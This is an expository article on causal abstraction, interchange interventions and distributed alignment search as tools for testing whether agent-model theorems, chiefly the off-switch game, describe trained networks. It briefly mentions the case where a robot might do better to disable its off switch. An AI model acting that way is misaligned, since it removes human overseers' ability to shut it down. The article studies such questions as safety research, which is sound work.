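# Causal abstraction as a formal link between neural networks and abstract agent models

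## The agent in a theorem and the trained network

Causal abstraction is a relation between two descriptions of one system, a detailed one and a simple one. It holds when changes to the detailed description, translated into the simple one, have the effects that the simple one predicts. Researchers have used it to study weather patterns, human brains and neural networks, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe in *Causal Abstraction*.

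Causal abstraction matters in AI safety because theorems about agents may not apply to trained networks. Much of the field's theory consists of theorems about an agent model, which is an idealised decision-maker with beliefs, a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), a set of options and a rule for choosing among them. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody writes beliefs or a utility function into it. The claim that a theorem's agent model correctly describes a particular network, called an applicability claim, needs its own evidence because the theorem's proof concerns only the agent model.

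### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine has reason to leave its off switch alone. The worry is that almost any goal gives a machine a motive to stay on, since it can't fetch coffee or do anything else once it is off.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the act and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. The act has utility u for the human, and switching the robot off yields 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but knows only a probability distribution over u. The human knows u and, in the basic version, is rational, meaning that she allows the act when u is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise.

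Acting at once is then worth E[u] to the robot, the average of u under its belief. Switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)], because the human passes every good act and turns every bad one into a 0. The theorem is that deferring is never worse than the better of the other two:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, the expected value of deferring, E[max(u, 0)], is at least E[u] and at least 0. The advantage of deferring over acting is the average harm that the human prevents, E[max(−u, 0)], and its advantage over switching off is the average good that she allows, E[max(u, 0)]. Both advantages are positive whenever the robot gives some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative. If the robot is certain of u, deferring only ties with the best alternative.

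All of the gain comes from the link between the human's decision and u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who presses the switch at random. Deferring to her yields a fixed fraction of E[u], which never exceeds the larger of E[u] and 0. They compare the case of a rational human to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

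In a simpler version with two outcomes, the act is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and deferring yields 10p, which is larger for every p below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that asking also carries a penalty c, say for the human's time. The original game has no such penalty, and the paper only suggests, as an extension, a penalty for disabling the switch. Deferring now yields 10p − c. It beats switching off when p > c/10, and it beats acting when 10p − c > 20p − 10, that is, when p < 1 − c/10. So deferring is best only when p lies between c/10 and 1 − c/10, and that range is empty if c is 5 or more.

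| p | Act | Switch off | Defer, free | Defer, c = 1 | Best when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Switch off |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Act |

Human error narrows the range in which the robot should defer, just as a cost does. If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether u is positive or negative, deferring yields 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e), so an error rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a cost of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less often when more is at stake. She lets the act through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With stakes of ±10 and β = 5, she errs about 12% of the time, and the robot should defer only for p between roughly 0.12 and 0.88. Their example of a human too unreliable to defer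 to is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

For a robot whose belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a general formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the act as u rises, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. Δ increases with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgment, and decreases as the robot's prior opinion gets stronger.

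### What the proof takes for granted

Some premises concern the world around the robot. The human has to be reliable enough, and her decision has to be the only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that, with another source available, a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls the bell-curve belief and the particular formula for human error unrealistic, and reworks the game to allow arbitrary beliefs. That is a useful repair, but the robot is still an agent with a belief and a rule of choice.

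The premises about what happens inside the robot are easier to overlook because they look like notation. In the numerical version, something in the robot must correspond to p, its degree of belief that the act is good, and must change with the evidence. The robot must use the human's utility to calculate what each option is worth given p and c, then choose by comparing the results. If a robot defers out of habit, or because its training rewarded polite requests for permission, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to keep deferring when circumstances change.

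These premises are easy to check for a hand-written program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who programs the robot to be more uncertain about u than the evidence warrants, which makes it more likely to defer but less useful. The designer can do this because the belief is a named variable in the code, whereas no one writes such a variable into a trained network.

### Two networks that make the same choices

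A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers through intermediate lists. Each list is a layer, and each entry in a layer is a neuron. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. Training uses many examples to adjust the weights in small steps so that the outputs improve. Large language models have billions of weights.

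Two tiny networks, built by hand for illustration, play the off-switch game. Each receives p and c and scores the three options, and the option with the highest score is the network's choice.

Network A has two neurons between input and output, with activations h₁ = 10p and h₂ = c. Its scores are 2h₁ − 10 for acting, h₁ − h₂ for deferring and 0 for switching off, which exactly equal the agent's values for these actions.

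Network B ignores c. Its neuron g₁ is 1 when p exceeds 0.1, its neuron g₂ is 1 when p exceeds 0.9, and each is 0 otherwise. Its scores are 3g₂ − 1 for acting, 2g₁ − 1 for deferring and 0 for switching off.

When c = 1, both networks make the same choices as the theorem's agent, except possibly at exact ties at the thresholds. If every training example had c = 1, no score on those examples could distinguish A from B. When the cost c is 3 and p is 0.8, the agent compares 6 for acting with 5 for deferring, and acts. A also acts, but B defers. The mismatch makes B more cautious than the agent in this case, but it can also make B less cautious. At c = 0 and p = 0.95, the agent defers and B acts without asking.

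### The Good Regulator theorem

The step from "behaves like a system with a belief" to "has a belief" has already caused trouble in the case of an older theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System*, announced a proof that any controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it controls, meaning the two match in structure, and concluded that making a model is necessary. People have since cited the result as proof that capable agents contain a model of the world.

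John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed that reading in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). On his account, Conant and Ashby showed that an optimal controller without needless randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then uses it to choose, though the controller need not reconstruct anything. Their notion of a model is so loose that a controller that copies its input to its output can count as one. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, and so gives no evidence that an agent needs one.

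Wentworth then proved a stronger version, in which a controller sees some data and must store a summary of it before seeing further data that determines which decision problem it faces. The theorem assumes that the controller decides optimally, that its summary holds no more information than optimal decisions require, and that the possible problems are varied enough for any two different beliefs to call for different choices in at least one of them. Under these assumptions, the summary must be the controller's exact probability distribution over the state of the system, up to a change of encoding.

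The off-switch example fits this if the evidence about the act comes first and the cost c comes later. If c can take any value between 0 and 5, then for any two values of p there is some cost at which the best action differs, so an optimal player with minimal memory has to store p itself. If c is always 1, the player needs to store only whether p is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between, which is all that network B stores.

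Under certain conditions, then, a theorem could supply the first premise of the off-switch proof, the belief, but someone has to show that a particular network meets those conditions. When a reader asked how the result would carry over to a large network in training, Wentworth replied that applying it to any particular one "would require some careful setup to make the causal structure match." One has to choose which parts of the network and its surroundings count as the system, the regulator, the stored map, the two inputs and the outcome, and the right choice varies by architecture. He expected that this could be done for most architectures in use, but he did not do it in the post and regarded it as enough technical work for a separate paper.

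### A forward pass as a causal model

Causal models provide a common language for matching the causal structure of the theorem's agent to that of the network. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with one function per variable that computes its value from the values of the others. An intervention either fixes a variable to a chosen value, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention, or replaces the function that computes it, which they call a soft intervention. One then reruns the model to see what changes downstream.

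A forward pass fits this definition without modification. The variables are the input numbers, the activations and the output scores, and the functions are the weighted sums and simple operations that the weights determine. Because each layer depends only on earlier ones, every input leads to exactly one setting of all the variables. Geiger and colleagues point out that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that we can measure and change each of its small parts with perfect precision, which we can't do with a brain, an economy or the weather. But a human reader learns nothing about beliefs or values from a list of several billion multiplications.

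Interventions can still reveal a difference that does not appear in the training examples. With p = 0.6 and c = 1, network A has activations h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 1. Its scores are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring, so it defers. If we run it again on the same input but hold h₁ at 9.5, the value it would have if p were 0.95, the scores become 9 and 8.5. The network then acts, as the agent would if its belief rose to 0.95. The standard test for such claims, the interchange intervention, is based on replacing an activation with its value from a run on another input. Holding h₂ at other values corresponds to changing the agent's cost.

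No part of network B can represent the cost of asking. Holding g₂ at 1 while p is 0.2 makes B act, which the agent would not do whatever the cost of asking, because acting is worth −6 to it. Holding g₁ at 0 while p is 0.8 makes B switch itself off, although acting is worth 6 and no cost of asking could make switching off the best choice.

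## When one causal model describes another

Network A responded to internal changes as the agent would, and network B did not. Defining this difference formally requires a low-level causal model (here the network), a high-level causal model (the simple description of it), and a rule for translating between them. Researchers have proposed several such definitions. They developed the stricter ones because the looser ones accept descriptions that almost nobody would want to accept.

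### Equal outputs

The simplest requirement for one causal model to describe another is that both give the same output for every input. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, treats such a description as a causal model with the inputs connected directly to the output.

A task from psychology shows why this is too weak. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. The correct answer is yes for two squares beside two circles, or for two pairs that each contain different objects. It is no if the objects match in only one of the pairs. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025)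 uses it as a running example.

Suppose each object is a 0 or a 1. One circuit for the task, the comparison circuit, has a variable S₁ that is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, a variable S₂ that is 1 if the last two are equal, and an output that is 1 if S₁ equals S₂. A second circuit, the shortcut circuit, also has a variable D₁ that compares the first two inputs, but its other variable, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂.

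The two circuits agree on all 16 possible inputs but behave differently when an internal variable is changed. Switching S₁ to its other value always flips the comparison circuit's answer, whereas switching D₁ has no effect because nothing downstream depends on it.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017 for models that include probabilities. Geiger and colleagues leave out the probabilities because a forward pass has none, and they allow a wider range of interventions.

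The definition needs a set of low-level interventions and a set of high-level ones. It also needs two translations. The function τ turns a complete state of the low-level model, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of the high-level model. The function ω turns each low-level intervention in the set into a high-level one. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for every low-level intervention i in the set,

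τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(L_i) is the state that the network, the low-level model, reaches after intervention i. To get the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate its final state. To get the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. Exact transformation holds when the two sides are always the same high-level state.

Both translations may leave some cases undefined, but the translation of states must reach every high-level state, and ω must reach every intervention in the high-level set. The function ω must also preserve inclusion, so if one intervention does everything another does, its translation must do everything the other's translation does.

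This equation is hard to satisfy if the set of interventions is large and varied. But the person making the claim chooses that set, as well as τ and ω, which leaves room for abuse.

In a two-variable chain where V copies U, fixing U at 1 leaves the chain in the same state as fixing both U and V at 1. The equation therefore holds whether ω translates "fix U" as "fix U" or as "fix both", although these are different interventions.

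The choice of interventions leaves a larger loophole. If the set contains only interventions on the inputs, the comparison circuit can be an exact transformation of a network that compares nothing and has no output. Suppose the network has four inputs and one other neuron, which is stuck at 0. τ can map every state in which that neuron is 0 to the state that the comparison circuit reaches on the same inputs. The states in which the neuron isn't 0 never arise, so τ can map them to whatever high-level states remain. The equation then holds for every intervention in the set, because τ does all the computing.

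### Letting τ decide which interventions count

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) tightened the definition with τ-abstractions, in which τ determines ω, which was previously a free choice. A low-level intervention counts as "fix S₁ at 0" only if the low-level states compatible with it translate into exactly those high-level states in which S₁ is 0. In the two-variable chain, fixing U at 1 is compatible with V being either 0 or 1, so it can only translate into fixing U alone.

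Strong abstraction also removes the choice of interventions. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, and the equation must hold for all low-level interventions that have a translation. The useless network fails the first requirement because no way of fixing its inputs or its stuck neuron translates to setting S₁ to 0 in the comparison circuit while leaving the circuit's other variables unfixed.

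### Separate neurons for separate variables

In a strong abstraction, τ still acts on whole states, but to run an experiment on a network, one needs to know which neurons to change to change S₁.

Beckers and Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and any variables left over go into a group that the high-level model ignores. A separate map for each group turns the values of its members into a value of the high-level variable. Together these maps determine τ and ω, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under them. Beckers and Halpern showed with examples that not every exact transformation is constructive.

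Geiger and colleagues prove that any such matching can be divided into three operations, which are ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences the description can leave out. They illustrate merging values with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

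Merging values can also make a description wrong without any sign of it in the outputs, as happens in one of their examples. The example is a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three neurons are y₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), y₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and y₃ = x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. For inputs 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

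We can ignore y₃, because the output can use x₁ + x₂ directly, and we can treat y₁ and y₂ as one variable with two components. The last step reduces this pair to a binary variable indicating whether x₁ is at least x₂. The simplified model returns x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues present the resulting model as a constructive abstraction of the network. It matches the network on every ordinary run but fails under intervention. For example, suppose the inputs stay at 5 and 3, but y₁ and y₂ are set to 0 and 2, the values they have for inputs 1 and 3. The yes-or-no variable is now "no", so the simplified model returns x₂, which is 3. The network returns half of 0 + 2 + 8, which is 5. The outputs differ because the final merge discarded the size of the difference between the inputs, which the output neuron uses.

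### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand a network that has the comparison circuit as a constructive abstraction. The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output, for a total of thirteen variables.

The first layer measures differences:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0), h₃ = max(x₃ − x₄, 0), h₄ = max(x₄ − x₃, 0)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above 0, so their sum, a = h₁ + h₂, is the gap between the first two inputs. In the same way b = h₃ + h₄ is the gap between the last two. The second layer computes max(a − b, 0), max(b − a, 0), a and b. The output neuron adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative result with 0:

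y = max(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b), 0)

With inputs of 0 and 1, y is 0, meaning yes, if both pairs match or both differ, and 0.01 if only one pair matches.

In the weight matrix that Geiger, Harding and Icard give for the last layer, both entries appear as 0.99 but should be −0.99. With positive weights, two mismatched pairs would give 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above 0, so the network would wrongly answer no. The formula for the corresponding network in the journal version subtracts these terms, which confirms the minus sign. For inputs of 0 and 1, the two weights could be 0. They matter when there are more than two kinds of object, because two mismatched pairs can then have gaps of different sizes, in which case |a − b| alone would not be 0.

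The mapping pairs the circuit's inputs with the network's inputs one to one. S₁ corresponds to neurons h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when they are equal. S₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄, and follows the same rule. The circuit's output corresponds to y, and is 1 when y is at most 0. No variable in the circuit corresponds to the network's second layer.

In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so in the circuit S₁ is 0, S₂ is 1 and the answer is 0. In the network, the first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Translating the network's values gives S₁ = 0 because h₁ and h₂ are unequal, S₂ = 1 because h₃ and h₄ are equal, and an answer of 0 because y is above 0. The two levels therefore agree on every variable.

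We can keep the same input and set S₂ to 0 in the circuit, as if the second pair differed. S₁ is still 0, so the two are equal and the answer changes to 1. The matching intervention on the network holds h₃ and h₄ at 1 and 0, the values they would have if the last two inputs were 1 and 0. Then a and b are both 1, y is max(0 − 1.98, 0) = 0, and the translated answer is 1. Holding h₃ and h₄ at 0 and 1 gives the same result, as it should, because both settings translate to S₂ = 0.

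| Input | Held fixed | Gaps a, b | y | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | nothing | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | h₃ = 1, h₄ = 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 | 2, 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

### Which interventions the claim covers

The abstraction fails in the last row of the table. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, because a number can't be both larger and smaller than another. If an intervention sets both to 1, the rule "equal means same" maps this state to S₁ = 1, so the circuit predicts yes. But the network adds the two values to get a gap of 2 and answers no.

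This does not refute the abstraction, because Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition covers only states that the network can reach. The maps for the groups may be undefined elsewhere, and they are undefined at h₁ = h₂ = 1, so the claim does not cover that state. Beckers and Halpern required the maps to be defined everywhere, and the comparison circuit would fail that stricter test under the rule given here.

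The claim still covers far more than ordinary behaviour. In the journal version, the larger network handles three shapes and has 81 possible inputs. The claim also covers 6,561 ways of combining an input with the state that one group of neurons has on a second input, and 531,441 ways of doing this with both groups at once. The accompanying code confirms that the two levels agree in all these cases.

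Equal outputs would support claims only about the 81 inputs, while constructive abstraction also supports claims such as "if the network had registered the second pair as different, it would have answered yes". A theorem about an agent depends on claims like this because it concerns what the agent would choose if it believed something else. These claims hold only for the interventions in the set, so a claim that the theorem applies to the network is incomplete unless it specifies that set.

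### Re-expressing the variables

Constructive abstraction fails for a network that stores two things in the same neurons, even if it stores them perfectly. Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example, a network that outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Between input and output are two neurons, r₁ and r₂, whose values are the inputs x₁ and x₂ after a rotation of 20 degrees:

r₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and r₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

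The output neuron undoes the rotation, adds the two numbers and checks whether the sum is 2.

Neither neuron represents x₁ or x₂ on its own. On the input (1, 1) the neurons are 1.28 and 0.60, and on (0, 1) they are 0.34 and 0.94. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (1, 1) and wants it to proceed as if x₁ were 0, but copies in only the first neuron's value from the (0, 1) run. The neurons are then 0.34 and 0.60. Undoing the rotation gives 0.12 and 0.68, which match no input.

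Changing the variables before grouping them solves this problem. A translation is an invertible function from the complete states of a model to complete states over a new set of variables. The new model's functions convert the new values back to the old variables, apply the old functions and convert the result forward again. Here the translation rotates r₁ and r₂ back by 20 degrees, so the new variables equal x₁ and x₂, and the output indicates whether their sum is 2. An invertible function that re-expresses a network's activations in this way is called an alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human goals.

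Fixing one of the new variables is a legitimate operation on the original network, though less direct than fixing a neuron's value. We let the network compute r₁ and r₂ as usual, rotate them back, set the first coordinate to 0, and rotate forward again. On the input (1, 1), this changes r₁ from 1.28 to 0.34 and r₂ from 0.60 to 0.94. The output neuron then gets a sum of 1 instead of 2 and returns 0, as it would for the input (0, 1).

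Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation is always an exact transformation of the original model, relative to the permitted operations. They require these operations to behave like setting variables to fixed values. The order of operations on different variables must not matter, and when two operations target the same variable, the later one must override the earlier. An operation that flips whatever value a variable would have had doesn't qualify, because doing it twice restores the original value.

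### Implementing an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a given algorithm. David Chalmers proposed that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this precise by combining the two operations above. A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a low-level model if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the low-level model, so one may re-express the low-level variables before grouping them. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is an abstraction under translation of the system.

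Trained networks need the translation step. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work found no sets of neurons that represented S₁ and S₂ in a network trained on the pair task, but that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal the comparison circuit.

The principle also gives an account of what an internal state represents. By Harding's earlier criteria, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can be wrong. S₂ meets all three. The intervention in the table's second row made the network register a matching pair as different and give a wrong answer. The possibility of error matters especially for agent models because beliefs can be false.

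But error complicates the account. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly, it implements without error a slightly odd algorithm that contains the same exception. To call the network mistaken, one has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits it less exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this preference might be justified by the simpler algorithm's predictive value, or by a larger system that treats the odd response as an error and corrects it.

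The definition so far requires only that the translation be invertible, which allows even the shortcut circuit to be translated into the comparison circuit. The translation keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with a new variable that is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Since D₁ holds S₁, and D₂ holds the final answer, which is 1 exactly when S₁ and S₂ are equal, the new variable always equals S₂. Applying the same rule to D₁ and the new variable recovers D₂, so the translation is invertible.

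So the comparison circuit is an abstraction under translation of a circuit in which D₁ affects nothing. This relies on elaborate interventions. Setting S₁ to 0, for example, corresponds to holding D₁ at 0 while replacing the function for D₂ with one that gives 1 when the last two inputs differ, and most of the effect comes from the replacement.

The shortcut circuit thus implements the comparison algorithm if any invertible function is allowed as a translation, but not if only rotations are. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the unrestricted version as a minimal account of implementation because it guarantees that someone who knows the translation can control the system through the algorithm's variables. They do so despite a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which implies that, under mild conditions and with no limit on translations, every network that solves a task implements every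 algorithm for it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think the objection to the shortcut circuit is really an objection to using the comparison algorithm to explain it. An explanation should help predict what the system will do on untried inputs. If a child solves the pair task with shapes and faces by the comparison algorithm, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve a version with shapes and arrows, because the only new step is feeding the arrows into the comparison that S₂ already makes. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives little reason to expect this, even if it fits every case so far. They conclude that the right restriction may differ between brains and networks, and between kinds of task.

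## Testing a description by swapping internal states

A causal abstraction claim predicts what a network will do when someone changes its internal state, so researchers can test the claim by making such changes. Arbitrary changes make poor tests. If a neuron never exceeds 10 on any input, holding it at 1,000 may break the network without showing what the neuron does in ordinary use. The interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, avoids this problem by copying values from another run of the same network. In the short talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) stressed that the network takes on these copied values for some input, unlike values produced by adding noise. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a formal class of interventions with the same restriction.

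### One swap, step by step

The experimenter starts with a network, a high-level model, and a hypothesis about which part of the network's state corresponds to a variable V in that model. One test uses two inputs, the base and the source.

1. Run the network on the source input and record the part of its state that supposedly corresponds to V.
2. Run the network on the base input, but hold that part at the recorded value and let the network recompute everything downstream.
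3. Do the same in the high-level model, taking V's value from the source and everything else from the base.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on the base b when V has the value it takes on the source s. As far as V is concerned, the high-level model H describes the network N if, for every pair of inputs b and s,

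IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

Π(V) is the set of neurons matched with V. The function κ translates the network's output into the high-level model's terms, for instance by picking the option with the highest score.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, keeps the third aside, and then adds it to the subtotal. The base input (1, 3, 5) gives 9 and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. The source's subtotal is 4 + 5 = 9, so replacing the base's subtotal with it should give 9 + 5 = 14. If copying the values of certain neurons from the source run into the base run makes the network output 14, that is evidence that those neurons hold the subtotal.

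The experimenter doesn't have to decide beforehand which activations represent which value of V. In the formal definition by Geiger and colleagues, the neurons' activations on an input represent the value V has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of V, no consistent translation exists and the claim fails.

### Moving a belief from one run to another

In the off-switch game, network A computes h₁ = 10p and h₂ = c, where p is the robot's belief that the act is good and c is the cost of asking. The hypothesis is that h₁ corresponds to the agent's belief.

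The agent defers on a base input with p = 0.6 and c = 1. It also defers on a source input with p = 0.95 and c = 0.2, where deferring is worth 9.3 and acting is worth 9. But an agent with the source's belief and the base's cost acts, because acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth only 8.5. Since the agent defers on both original inputs, a network can't pass this test by keeping the base's answer or copying the source's.

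Network A passes because its source run has h₁ = 9.5, the value that made the network act in the earlier intervention on the same base input.

Network C, also built by hand for illustration, stores only the decision. Its neuron k₁ is 1 when 10p + c exceeds 10, its neuron k₂ is 1 when 10p exceeds c, and each is 0 otherwise. Its scores are 3k₁ − 1 for acting, 2k₂ − 1 for deferring and 0 for switching off. Apart from exact ties, its choice matches the agent's for every p and every cost c below 5. But k₁ is 0 and k₂ is 1 on both the base and the source, so copying either neuron or both from the source changes nothing, and C still defers. Applying an alignment map to the layer doesn't help, because any function gives the same result on two identical states.

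Network D follows a fixed rule of deferring whenever p exceeds 0.1 and otherwise switching off. It has the same neurons as A, but its scores are −1 for acting, h₁ − 1 for deferring and 0 for switching off. When h₁ rises from 6 to 9.5, the score for deferring rises to 8.5 and the score for acting stays at −1, so D still defers.

| | Base | Source | Base with the source's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
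| Agent | Defer | Defer | Act |
| Network A | Defer | Defer | Act |
| Network C | Defer | Defer | Defer |
| Network D | Defer | Defer | Defer |

Ordinary testing would eventually show that D differs from the agent, because D defers at p = 0.95 and c = 1, where the agent acts. It would never show that C differs as long as costs stay below 5. D does contain the belief p, which can be read exactly from h₁. A probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, would therefore find a belief in D, although the belief never affects whether D acts. Geiger and colleagues describe this as the basic limitation of probes, since nothing guarantees that the information a probe finds plays a causal role.

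### Interchange intervention accuracy

Each pair of inputs gives one pass or fail result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the experimenter tests every pair and the score is 100%, the equation above holds for V. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly states that a perfect score for all variables means every intervention has the same effect in both models. Most networks have too many pairs to test, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

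The two kinds of accuracy can come apart even in a tiny network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built one that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its neurons are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons to swap, which makes 32 tests, and the network fails 6 of them, for an IIA of 81.25%.

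One swap that fails uses the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Copying h₁ from the source should make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. On a real input of (1, 1), the sum is 1.05, because each neuron receives an extra 0.05 from the other input. After the swap, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, both without the extra 0.05, so the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Each value comes from a real run, but no input produces both together.

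### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole neurons can fail when a layer stores its variables in rotated form, as the neurons r₁ and r₂ did earlier. We can mix network A's belief and cost in a similar way:

e₁ = 0.6 × 10p + 0.8c and e₂ = −0.8 × 10p + 0.6c

The output weights undo the mixture, so the scores don't change. The base state is now (4.4, −4.2) and the source state is (5.86, −7.48). Copying e₁ from the source into the base gives scores of about 3.8 for acting and 4.7 for deferring. Copying e₂ gives 7.2 and 9.6, and copying both reproduces the source run. The network defers every time, so every swap of whole neurons fails, although the network computes exactly what A computes. Rotating the states back gives (6, 1) for the base and (9.5, 0.2) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9.5, 1), which rotates forward to (6.5, −7). The network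 then acts, so this swap succeeds.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The experimenter picks a layer, whose activations form a list h of d numbers. An orthogonal matrix R, a d × d table of numbers whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, turns h into new coordinates z = Rh. Multiplying by R rotates the activations, possibly with a reflection, but never stretches them. Multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, undoes the transformation.

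The experimenter also decides how many of the new coordinates to assign to V. These coordinates span the subspace for V. A distributed interchange intervention takes them from the source and the rest from the base, then rotates back:

h_new = Rᵀ(m ⊙ Rh_s + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_b)

Here h_s and h_b are the layer's activations on the source and the base, m is a list with 1 for each coordinate assigned to V and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If R leaves the activations unrotated, this is an ordinary swap of neurons. With several high-level variables, each gets its own coordinates and can have its own source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the underlying hypothesis that the layer divides into perpendicular parts, one for each variable and one for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

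Training R requires a set of pairs and a label for each. The high-level model supplies the label y(b, s), which is its output on the base with V taken from the source. The network, run with h_new in place of h_b, gives a probability P_R to each possible output. The loss is

L(R) = Σ −log P_R(y(b, s))

summed over the training pairs. It is large when the network gives the predicted output a low probability. Gradient descent then adjusts R in small steps to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen throughout, so the search can change only where it looks for V.

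In the mixed version of network A, suppose R starts with no rotation and V gets the first coordinate. On the pair above, with scores converted to probabilities by the standard exponential formula, acting has a probability of 0.28 and the loss is 1.29. At the right rotation, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The loss stays above 0 because the scores for acting and deferring are close, at 9 and 8.5. A direction 20 degrees away from the right one would reduce the loss on this pair further, to 0.35, but it would copy some of the cost along with the belief, a mistake that would show up only on other pairs.

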